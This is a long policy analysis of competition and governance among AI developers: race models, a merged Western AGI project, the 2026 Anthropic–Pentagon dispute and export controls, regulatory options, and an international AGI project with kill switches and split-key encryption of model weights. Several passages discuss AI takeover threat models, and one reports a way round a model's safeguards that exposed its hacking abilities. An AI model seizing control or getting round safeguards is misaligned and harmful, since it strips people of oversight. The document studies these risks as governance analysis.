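| Two companies racing | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 81% |
| Three companies, only one of which slows to the pace of the common rule | 57% |
| Three companies under a common rule on speed | 6% |

Going from three companies to two helps much less than binding all three to a common rule. By Gan's formula, a single company with no rivals would choose the same pace as three companies under the rule, because in neither case could a company gain by getting ahead. A country that could enforce such a rule could therefore make three companies as cautious as a monopoly. This assumes that three companies moving at a given pace are no more dangerous than one. If each company adds its own chance of an accident, a monopoly would still be somewhat safer.

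The models differ on what a single careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its rivals to also slow down if its commitment is credible. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so the risk stays at 57%.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if the United States merged its AGI developers, or closed all but the leading one. Merging them would probably require substantial government involvement, perhaps even nationalisation.

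Merging the American developers into a single project could have good or bad effects on the race with China. Pooling their compute might lengthen their lead and give them time to slow down at the most dangerous moment. But China might merge its own developers in response, and might do it more efficiently. A single project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, or provoke China into blockading Taiwan. And a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was already arguing against a pause because of China: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

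Inside the West, a merger would remove the competition between companies, though teams within the project might still compete. Forethought thinks regulation could achieve some of the same benefit. It also points out that competition can improve safety, which the formal models mostly ignore. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, and may win customers with a safer product. It is unclear how strong this effect is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence that such measures work over the long term.

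A single project would have fewer systems to defend against theft of model weights, and more government help defending them. It would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep the weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China. It also thinks the US government could protect several companies well enough. This is debatable, because if several companies have equally dangerous models, a thief needs to break into only the least secure one.

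A single project would more clearly concentrate power. It would have no competitors with the expertise to expose its misconduct and no commercial reason to sell its best models. It would also work more closely with the president, which would make an AI-enabled coup easier. The government could limit this concentration of power by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by restricting how the project earns and spends money. But a later government, or the project itself, could abandon these policies, whereas competing companies have to keep selling good models to survive.

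Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether merging would be good or bad. It tentatively guesses that merging would be bad on balance, because the extra concentration of power would outweigh the benefits. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

### The objection about AI takeover

The main objection is that Forethought gives too little weight to AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Each separate project is another chance to build an AI that nobody can control, and one such AI may be enough for a catastrophe. A president can abuse control of an AI only if people still control it, so the more likely takeover is, the less likely it is that a president could use AI to become a dictator.

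Forethought acknowledges that its guess could be wrong for this reason. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field estimate, and it hasn't calculated how the two dangers compare.

Whether merging is safer depends heavily on the chance of AI takeover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a merger cuts that chance by a fifth but raises the chance of a dictatorship, if people keep control, from 5% to 10%, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of takeover with several projects is 10%, the total chance of either disaster is 14.5% with several projects and 17.2% with one, so merging is worse. If the chance of takeover with several projects is 50%, the totals are 52.5% and 46%, so merging is better. The totals are equal when that chance is about 22%.

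People who expect an AI takeover therefore have a serious reason to reject Forethought's conclusion. But they also need to show that a merger would reduce the risk. If it made China race harder without reducing the risk, merging would be worse unless takeover were certain. Pooled compute could also bring dangerous AI sooner, leaving less time for safety research. The disagreement is thus partly about how hard AI is to control and partly about how China would react to a merger.

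### Training AGI in secret

Competition does little to restrain developers if nobody outside knows what they have built. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task, and thinks there is a good chance somebody will train it before 2030.

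Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would make both loss of control and concentration of power more likely. If only a developer's staff know about an AGI, outside scientists can't look for mistakes in its training or challenge the evidence that it is safe. The few people who know can also decide whom it should obey before the legislature or the public can object.

Kokotajlo used to think that announcing progress would make rivals speed up, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about the progress whether or not the American public is told. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

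Not all of the race models support Kokotajlo, who wants openness most near the end of a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive at that stage, when everyone can see what remains to be done, and they find that public knowledge is most dangerous in a decisive race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives him better support. It models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is moderate, they may still race, but the fear of setting off a race can keep them both at a safe pace. If new models stay hidden until release, however, a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. A longer delay makes cheating more tempting, although a high enough risk can keep both firms careful even then.

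The difference comes from what the firms can do with the information. Armstrong and colleagues' teams each make one choice, so learning that a rival is close can only frighten them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and responding, which is more like the AI industry, where companies release new models every few months. On balance, this favours developers being open about what their models can do, at least if they are willing to slow down together.

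Developers can be open in this way without publishing weights or training methods, which could help other companies catch up. For example, when METR studied Anthropic's research, it examined evidence that Anthropic then kept out of the public report.

### Developers and the people who check them

Merging AI developers into one project doesn't have to reduce the number of parties that can inspect a model or stop it. A single project could admit inspectors from Congress, the courts and several foreign governments. Having several developers doesn't guarantee such checks, since five companies could keep their best models secret and have no effective outside oversight.

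Having several developers can help expose dangerous faults, because rival companies employ many of the people who could recognise them and have a reason to make them public. But rivals normally see only the products a competitor releases, and they might exaggerate its faults to win customers. Government inspectors could examine models before release, though they would need enough expertise and legal power to act on what they found.

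Forethought suggests two ways to combine the arrangements. In the first, several companies could keep building AI but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. In the second, one project could do the basic training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that adapt and sell them. The first plan seems safer against tyranny, because a sole builder might ignore its inspectors once it had much better AI than they did. A company with close rivals would find that harder.

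Safety checks alone may not be enough to make competition between developers safe. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six American companies promised to have internal safety teams and outside auditors, but the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, raising the share of compute that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, partly because the companies also develop AI faster.

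A common rule on speed would reduce the risk much more, but it would lengthen the dangerous period from 18 months to 69. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, so an American rule that strict could let China take the lead. If the rule can delay development by no more than a year, Gan's estimate of the risk falls only to 47%. A single American project would face the same limit on delay, unless merging gave it a much longer lead or China agreed to slow down too.

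## Who has the last word inside a country: the government or the companies

A shared rule on how fast to develop AI would work only if governments could make their AI companies obey it. The US government tested its power over American developers several times in 2026. It blacklisted Anthropic for restricting how the armed forces could use its model, then forced the company to withdraw two newer models, and persuaded OpenAI to delay one of its own. Officials mostly relied on laws that Congress had passed for other purposes, and two courts have reached opposite conclusions about whether the blacklisting was legal.

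### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon made a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the negotiations in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

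Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He objected to surveillance because AI could do things lawmakers had never considered, so a promise to obey existing law would do little to protect people. An agency might, for instance, buy location records that are legally on sale and use AI to work out where millions of people sleep, worship and protest.

The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that his other suppliers would never hold a veto over the military. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. No commander would want to make that call during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier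 of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Elected leaders, unlike Amodei, also answer to voters for how they use force.

Anthropic's control was weaker than the word "veto" suggests. Lin found that once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic could not see users' requests, change the model or switch it off. The two restrictions were contractual promises that the Pentagon could have broken without Anthropic noticing. The company's real power came from training Claude, because it could train the model to refuse certain tasks. Even then, the Pentagon and the cloud providers tested each new model before anyone used it in operations.

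On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats were inconsistent, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3. Segal points out that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran at the time.

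### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, so Anthropic had to fight it in two courts. The first statute lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. On August 27 Lin ruled that Hegseth had used it unlawfully. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute also did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying "we are very close here" on a contract. By April, officials were also discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

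The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Two of the three judges on the panel sided with the Pentagon on September 25, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). They accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The deciding question was whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave words such as "deny" and "manipulate" their neutral dictionary meanings, so a supplier's actions could make it a risk whatever its motives. The third judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, and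 that openly stated restrictions did not qualify.

CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reasonably worries that the Pentagon can now treat ordinary licence terms as a security threat. Doubts about whether Claude would do what a commander needed were a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to put an American company in a category that Congress created for saboteurs.

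Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

So far the Pentagon has given up most of its own use of Claude and Anthropic has lost military revenue, but Anthropic still decides how to train the model. The Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with it around the time Hegseth cut Anthropic off, and in May eight AI companies agreed to put their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Competition between developers therefore makes it easier for a government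 to get around a company's objections.

Still, Anthropic's refusal won support. Employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side, and so did retired military officers and 149 former judges. If enough engineers at every company felt the same way, the Pentagon could no longer solve its problem by changing suppliers.

### What the government gained in June

The June 2 executive order gave the government some power to inspect models before release, but only with the developer's consent. The public cannot easily judge how officials use that power. In a September letter published by the AI policy campaign group ARI (2026), a coalition urged Trump to release the framework behind the order and objected to a confidential process for giving the government early access.

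Three days after that order, Trump signed the memorandum on national security AI, which applied the Pentagon's position on Anthropic to AI suppliers generally. It relies on the government's freedom to choose what it buys, so it is probably much easier to defend in court than the blacklisting. A company can keep its restrictions if it is willing to lose the government as a customer. In terms of the six powers, the government gained a stronger claim to use AI as it likes and some influence over how developers direct their models.

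The Commerce Department went further on June 12, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts reports that an American company had warned officials about a way round the models' safeguards that gave access to their full hacking abilities. Anthropic had no way to block only foreigners at short notice, so it responded to the export order by shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans.

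The department cited a law on emerging technologies that are essential to national security and a rule about exports that might help foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown considers the department's use of both unprecedented. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

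The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and both models returned the next day. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Anthropic had added cybersecurity safeguards during weeks of talks. It was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government had gained some say over how Anthropic directed its models by using its power to stop them.

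The administration pressured OpenAI into delaying the public release of GPT-5.6 and influenced the product without issuing an order, though OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models for more than two weeks. OpenAI first released the models only to selected partners, then opened them to the public on July 9 after officials gave what the company called a green light. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them. He thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

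A government needs to be able to act quickly when a model could help attackers break into hospitals or power stations. These methods were quick, but not very fair or understandable. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order to Anthropic, and nobody outside the talks knows what OpenAI changed. If an official had asked for a favour unrelated to safety, the public would probably not have found out.

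### The Accord and the NSA's request

The White House Accord of September 29 relies on promises from the six companies that signed it, which agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and police themselves. In October the president's new AI task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, so officials would need some other law, such as export controls, to punish a company that broke its word.

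On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed that the companies would hire outside auditors by December 31 and meet deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. This gives auditors some of the power to inspect, but the companies choose and pay them. Financial auditors are in the same position and sometimes miss or hide fraud, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. Financial audits work as well as they do partly because the law requires them and lets investors sue. The accord creates no such liability and doesn't let auditors stop a model.

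The government has also tried to influence what companies do with models internally. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. The agency also wanted to limit any further work to a small team in contact with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

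The NSA's request concerns the power to use AI, and so far the companies have kept that power. There is a good case for keeping a weakness secret until it is fixed. But the NSA also spies on foreign communications and may want to exploit a weakness that banks and hospitals would want fixed. Neither the agency nor the companies should settle that conflict alone, because most people who depend on the codes work for neither.

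### An aviation regulator or an industry body

Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have each proposed a more permanent arrangement. Amodei wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government agency that approves aircraft designs before airlines can fly them and can ground a fleet afterwards. Hassabis wants a body funded by the AI industry.

An agency like the FAA would have the power to inspect AI companies and stop their work under a law written for AI. Companies could read the standards before they trained a model, instead of learning of the government's objections after release. The agency's biggest problem would probably be a lack of expertise. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. An AI agency could find it even harder to avoid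 relying on the companies it regulated, because they pay researchers far more than a government does and release new models every few months.

Industry money could attract better experts, but a body that depended on the companies might hesitate to offend them. American finance partly solves this problem with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Brokerage firms fund it, but the law requires most of them to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. A similar body for AI would be much stronger than the auditors under the accord, even if the same companies paid for both.

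The choice also depends on which abuse seems more likely. The president nominates the head of the FAA, so a president might use a similar AI agency against a company he disliked. After the treatment of Anthropic, this worry is plausible. An industry body would be harder for a president to use that way, but the biggest companies might use it against small competitors by requiring tests that only they could afford. Compulsory membership, government supervision and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce both dangers, but would make regulation somewhat slower.

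### Nationalising the companies

Some people think regulation is too weak for a technology this powerful and want the state to own it. They argue that if AGI gave its owner the power to reshape the economy and the armed forces, voters should be able to dismiss the people in charge of it, and they cannot dismiss Amodei or Altman. Public owners could also delay a release without worrying about the share price. A government can vet staff, use classified facilities and share intelligence about foreign hackers, which would help protect the model weights. The public would also receive the profits.

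A president probably couldn't nationalise AI companies alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from taking over the country's steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. Congress could nationalise AI companies by law, but the Constitution would require it to compensate their owners. The government might also have to take on the companies' enormous bills for computing hardware.

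In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" forms such as government shareholdings. He argues that markets show which ideas work because companies can try many of them and fail. Under state ownership, he says, political pressure would influence officials' decisions about which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

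Thierer's argument about innovation is persuasive for most products, but it doesn't deal fully with a model that could be dangerous. A government that thought companies were moving too fast might welcome some delay, and a bad experiment with superintelligence could harm far more people than just the company's customers. People who fear a Chinese lead have more reason to accept his argument, because a slow state monopoly could let China win.

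The more serious danger is that a head of state who already commands the army and police would also control the AI. If the Pentagon had owned Anthropic, a manager who objected to autonomous weapons could have resigned or complained to a superior. There would have been no contract for the company to refuse and probably no lawsuit, and the public might never have heard about the disagreement.

Supporters of nationalisation can rightly reply that private ownership is a poor safeguard, since a company's principles may not outlast its current leaders or a bad year. But public control doesn't require public ownership. In June the government stopped two models and influenced three without buying any shares. Nationalisation would mainly add the powers to build models and profit from them, and a government needs neither to keep a dangerous model off the market.

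### Letting each side check the other

Segal wants a "productive and predictable balance of power" between AI companies and the state, and he says the quarrel over Anthropic shows that the United States lacks one. He argues that overstepping or politicising the relationship could slow American innovation and make foreign partners less willing to rely on American technology.

A balance like this would let the government stop a dangerous model if it gave its reasons and a court could review them. A company could refuse work it considered wrong. It might lose the contract, but the government could not then try to ruin its other business. Both sides had some of these protections in 2026. Lin's court protected Anthropic from the wider boycott, and the Commerce Department acted within days of hearing about a security problem. But the appeals court left the Pentagon with broad power to blacklist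 companies, and no statute sets out when the government may withdraw a model.

Mutual checks can fail because each side also needs the other. Companies want contracts, export licences and electricity, while officials want the best models before anyone else has them. The two sides may find it easier to make private bargains than to restrain each other. The talks over GPT-5.6 could have been an honest discussion of safety or the start of such bargaining, and outsiders cannot tell which. The balance also gives very little to people who are neither officials nor employees of AI companies.

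Congress could represent Americans better than either the Pentagon or Anthropic does. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) already treats the dispute as a matter for legislators. A law against using AI for mass surveillance of Americans would bind every supplier and every agency, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by moving its contract from Anthropic to OpenAI. The law would also answer Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives, because elected representatives would have written it. The president could still break the law in secret, which is a reason for companies to keep the right to refuse.

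### How the Chinese state directs its companies

Chinese companies are much less able to refuse their government. The Communist Party uses a policy called military-civil fusion to speed the transfer of technology such as AI from private companies to the armed forces. Segal acknowledges that companies and officials do not always want the same things, but he considers the stability of their relationship one of China's competitive advantages.

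The Chinese state has many ways to make companies do what it wants. Companies with at least three Communist Party members must have a Party organisation. Since 2023, developers of most public chatbots have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the chatbots' output must reflect "core socialist values". State bodies also hold small special shareholdings in some internet companies, which give them far more rights than an investment of that size normally would. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators less than two weeks earlier.

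Private companies still build most of China's models and earn most of the profits, but the state has the final say over how they direct those models and can inspect or stop them. Officials depend on the companies' engineers and listen to business when they want growth. But a Chinese developer that publicly refused the army's terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's, could not expect a judge to protect it.

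This difference would affect any agreement between the two governments. Beijing could make Chinese companies follow a deal for as long as the Party wanted to keep it, but China has few independent companies, courts or journalists that could tell foreigners if the Party stopped honoring it. Washington might have to defend the same deal in court against an American company that had never agreed to it.

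## An AI project owned by several governments

Governments that cannot rely on one another to control their AI companies could build AI together in a joint project. They would pay for one developer, own what it made and share the main decisions. William MacAskill of Forethought, who has drafted a treaty for such a project, wants it to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise can.

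A regulator has a much smaller job than a joint project. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects reactors but owns no power stations. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is closer to a joint project, since its member states pay for its machines together. But CERN publishes its discoveries, and a country wouldn't gain power over its neighbours by making them first. A joint AGI project would have to keep its model weights secret and decide whom the model should obey, so its members would have far more to disagree about.

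### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed joint ownership of a dangerous technology in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the State Department published that spring, recommended an international authority that would do nuclear research itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the reason was that an authority that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats.

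Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a tougher version in a speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger the world, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch argued that ownership would make inspection easier. If only the authority may run dangerous plants, finding anyone else running one is enough to prove a violation. This would work less well for AI, because a data centre serving ordinary customers looks much like one training a forbidden model.

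Baruch also thought a member might seize a plant on its own territory and could then make a bomb within 12 months. He therefore wanted to spread the plants around the world and punish violators quickly, with no country able to veto the punishment. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had deliberately avoided both punishment and the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

The two sides also disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying the existing ones. In December the commission adopted Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council. By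 early 1947 the plan had no real chance of taking effect, according to the Department of Energy's *international control*.

Better drafting probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts, from documents in Stalin's files, that in August 1945 he ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In late 1946 the Soviet side added international inspection to its own proposal, after a scientific adviser warned that it seemed to oppose verification altogether. But forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his.

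*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons that people working on AI have drawn from this history, including that a rival will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. GovAI's *International Control of Powerful Technology* adds that support for radical schemes of international control can be broad but tenuous. The United States also has less to offer now than in 1946, when it had a monopoly on the bomb, because Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones.

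### How Intelsat began

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a more encouraging precedent. Congress created a private company called COMSAT in 1962 to work with other countries on the network. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own the network and had COMSAT manage it. Intelsat launched its first satellite the next year and reached every continent by 1969, in time for the broadcast of the moon landing.

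The United States had the technology and money to build the Intelsat satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why it chose to work with partners. The US wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and imposing an American system on them would have spoiled it. The US also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly network that served mainly rich countries. It kept the UN out of the negotiations because it feared Soviet delays and expected poorer countries to demand one vote per country.

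Votes depended on each country's expected use of the satellites. The United States began with 60.1%, partly because long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, counted towards its total. Its share could not fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so some Europeans had to agree. After 60 days without agreement, an extra 8.5 points were enough for certain decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

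The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not build a rival system and because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

That renegotiation would be the hardest part to repeat with AGI. The United States could not make its allies powerless in nine years of controlling satellites, but it might be able to in a few years of controlling AGI. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. After a fast intelligence explosion, the United States might no longer need anything from its allies by the time they negotiated those arrangements.

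### The plan for "Intelsat for AGI"

The core idea of MacAskill's January 2026 plan is that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). The United States would control the rest, which should make the plan more attractive to Washington and keep the project from stalling.

There would be nine founders. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share secret intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because chipmaking depends on them. Taiwan is just as essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The founders and others would divide the equity as follows:

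- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing" would receive 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and own the models they built. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill would accept that in return for a lead big enough for the project to pause at dangerous moments.

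Members would agree not to use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train any model unless the project approved. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running at 40% of their top speed, could do that many in about two and a half weeks. The project would also check that an approved model was not learning to automate AI research.

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it kept to the same limit and did not attack members. It would get a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

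The hired companies would therefore have the power to build, and profits would be shared in proportion to equity. The founders would direct the model by voting on its basic principles, which should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. Every founder would have access to switches that could stop the data centres. The draft has little detail on how founders would inspect the companies' work, but a government could hardly vote sensibly on releasing a model that its experts had not examined.

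### Counting the votes

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. The other members would have at most 48% of the votes, so the United States could always pass these decisions alone, and the others could never pass anything it opposed. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). Such decisions include choosing the company, setting the model's principles, deploying a model, releasing its weights, judging whether a country is in good standing and amending the treaty.

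How much support the United States needed for a major decision would depend on who bought the 23%, because companies and individuals would get no votes. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The possibilities are:

| Who holds the 23% | Does the 10% carry votes? | US share of the votes | Further equity the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52 of 100, or 52% | 14.7 points |
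| Countries | No | 52 of 90, or 57.8% | 8 points |
| Companies and individuals | Yes | 52 of 77, or 67.5% | None |
| Companies and individuals | No | 52 of 67, or 77.6% | None |

If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other founders would together have 67% of the votes, just over the two thirds they need. One dissenting ally could then force the United States to look for votes outside the founding group. But if shares bought by companies and individuals carried no votes, the United States would have two thirds of the votes by itself once those buyers held 22 of the 23 percentage points, or only 12 if the 10% carried no votes either.

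The United States might start with two thirds of the votes anyway, because the project would sell the 23% in stages and unsold shares presumably wouldn't carry votes. The United States would then have at least 67.5% at the outset, when members would probably be choosing the company and the model's first principles.

The founders' consent would be the only remaining check. The United States would need five of its eight partners, so any four could block a decision, such as the other Five Eyes countries or the four chipmaking countries. But the voting clause in MacAskill's draft treaty includes only the two-thirds vote, not the founders' consent. Under that clause, the United States could make every major decision alone and rewrite the treaty.

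This looks like an easily corrected drafting mistake, since MacAskill's explanation of the plan includes the founders' consent. The treaty could also copy Intelsat by requiring a fixed amount of support beyond the American votes, which would work no matter who bought the other shares.

### Whether the United States would join

MacAskill thinks the United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a more secure supply of chips. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If countries in good standing got their 10% free and everyone else paid in proportion to their equity, the American share would be about $578 billion. This would save the US government money only if it would otherwise pay for such a run itself, but private investors currently pay for frontier models.

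The allies could also threaten to withhold lithography machines, sell them to China or start a rival project. MacAskill admits that many of these moves seem very unlikely today. He expects countries to behave differently if they believe superintelligence is close, because they would fear losing all their power. He also thinks the United States would be more willing to join if its leaders expected an intelligence explosion, but that they probably won't expect one.

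The US government has been moving away from sharing control of AI with its allies. In June it cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, and the proposed MATCH Act would override Dutch export rules without giving the Netherlands any say over American AI. If the US government can get what it needs from allies this way, it has little reason to offer them votes in a joint project.

The plan would also face domestic opposition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could no longer train frontier models without the project's approval, and a company that lost the contract might lose its main business. Congress would probably have to pass a law against the wishes of some of the country's most valuable companies. Even MacAskill has grown more hesitant about the plan. In notes to a forum version, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he says that an intelligence explosion may be more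 muted than he thought and that ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment.

The United States seems unlikely to join for now, but that could change quickly after a serious accident or an obvious leap in AI's abilities. This is MacAskill's main reason for working out the details in advance.

### Whether the locks would hold

The allies' greatest fear would be that the United States used the project to build AGI and then took it over. Half of the computing power would be in the United States. As technical safeguards, MacAskill proposes kill switches in the data centres and encrypted model weights that no country could unlock alone.

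For the weights, he suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which would divide the decryption key among the founders. Suppose nine founders want any two of them to be able to recover the key, which is a number. They draw a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number, and each founder receives a different point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so a single founder learns nothing about the key, but two founders can combine their points to determine the line and see where it crosses the axis. To require six founders instead of two, they replace the line with a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine.

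The encryption is mathematically sound, but it protects the weights only in storage. A chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and people with physical control of the chips might be able to copy the decrypted weights. MacAskill proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible". The company's researchers would also know how the project trained the model, so a government that couldn't steal the weights might order the researchers to train another model.

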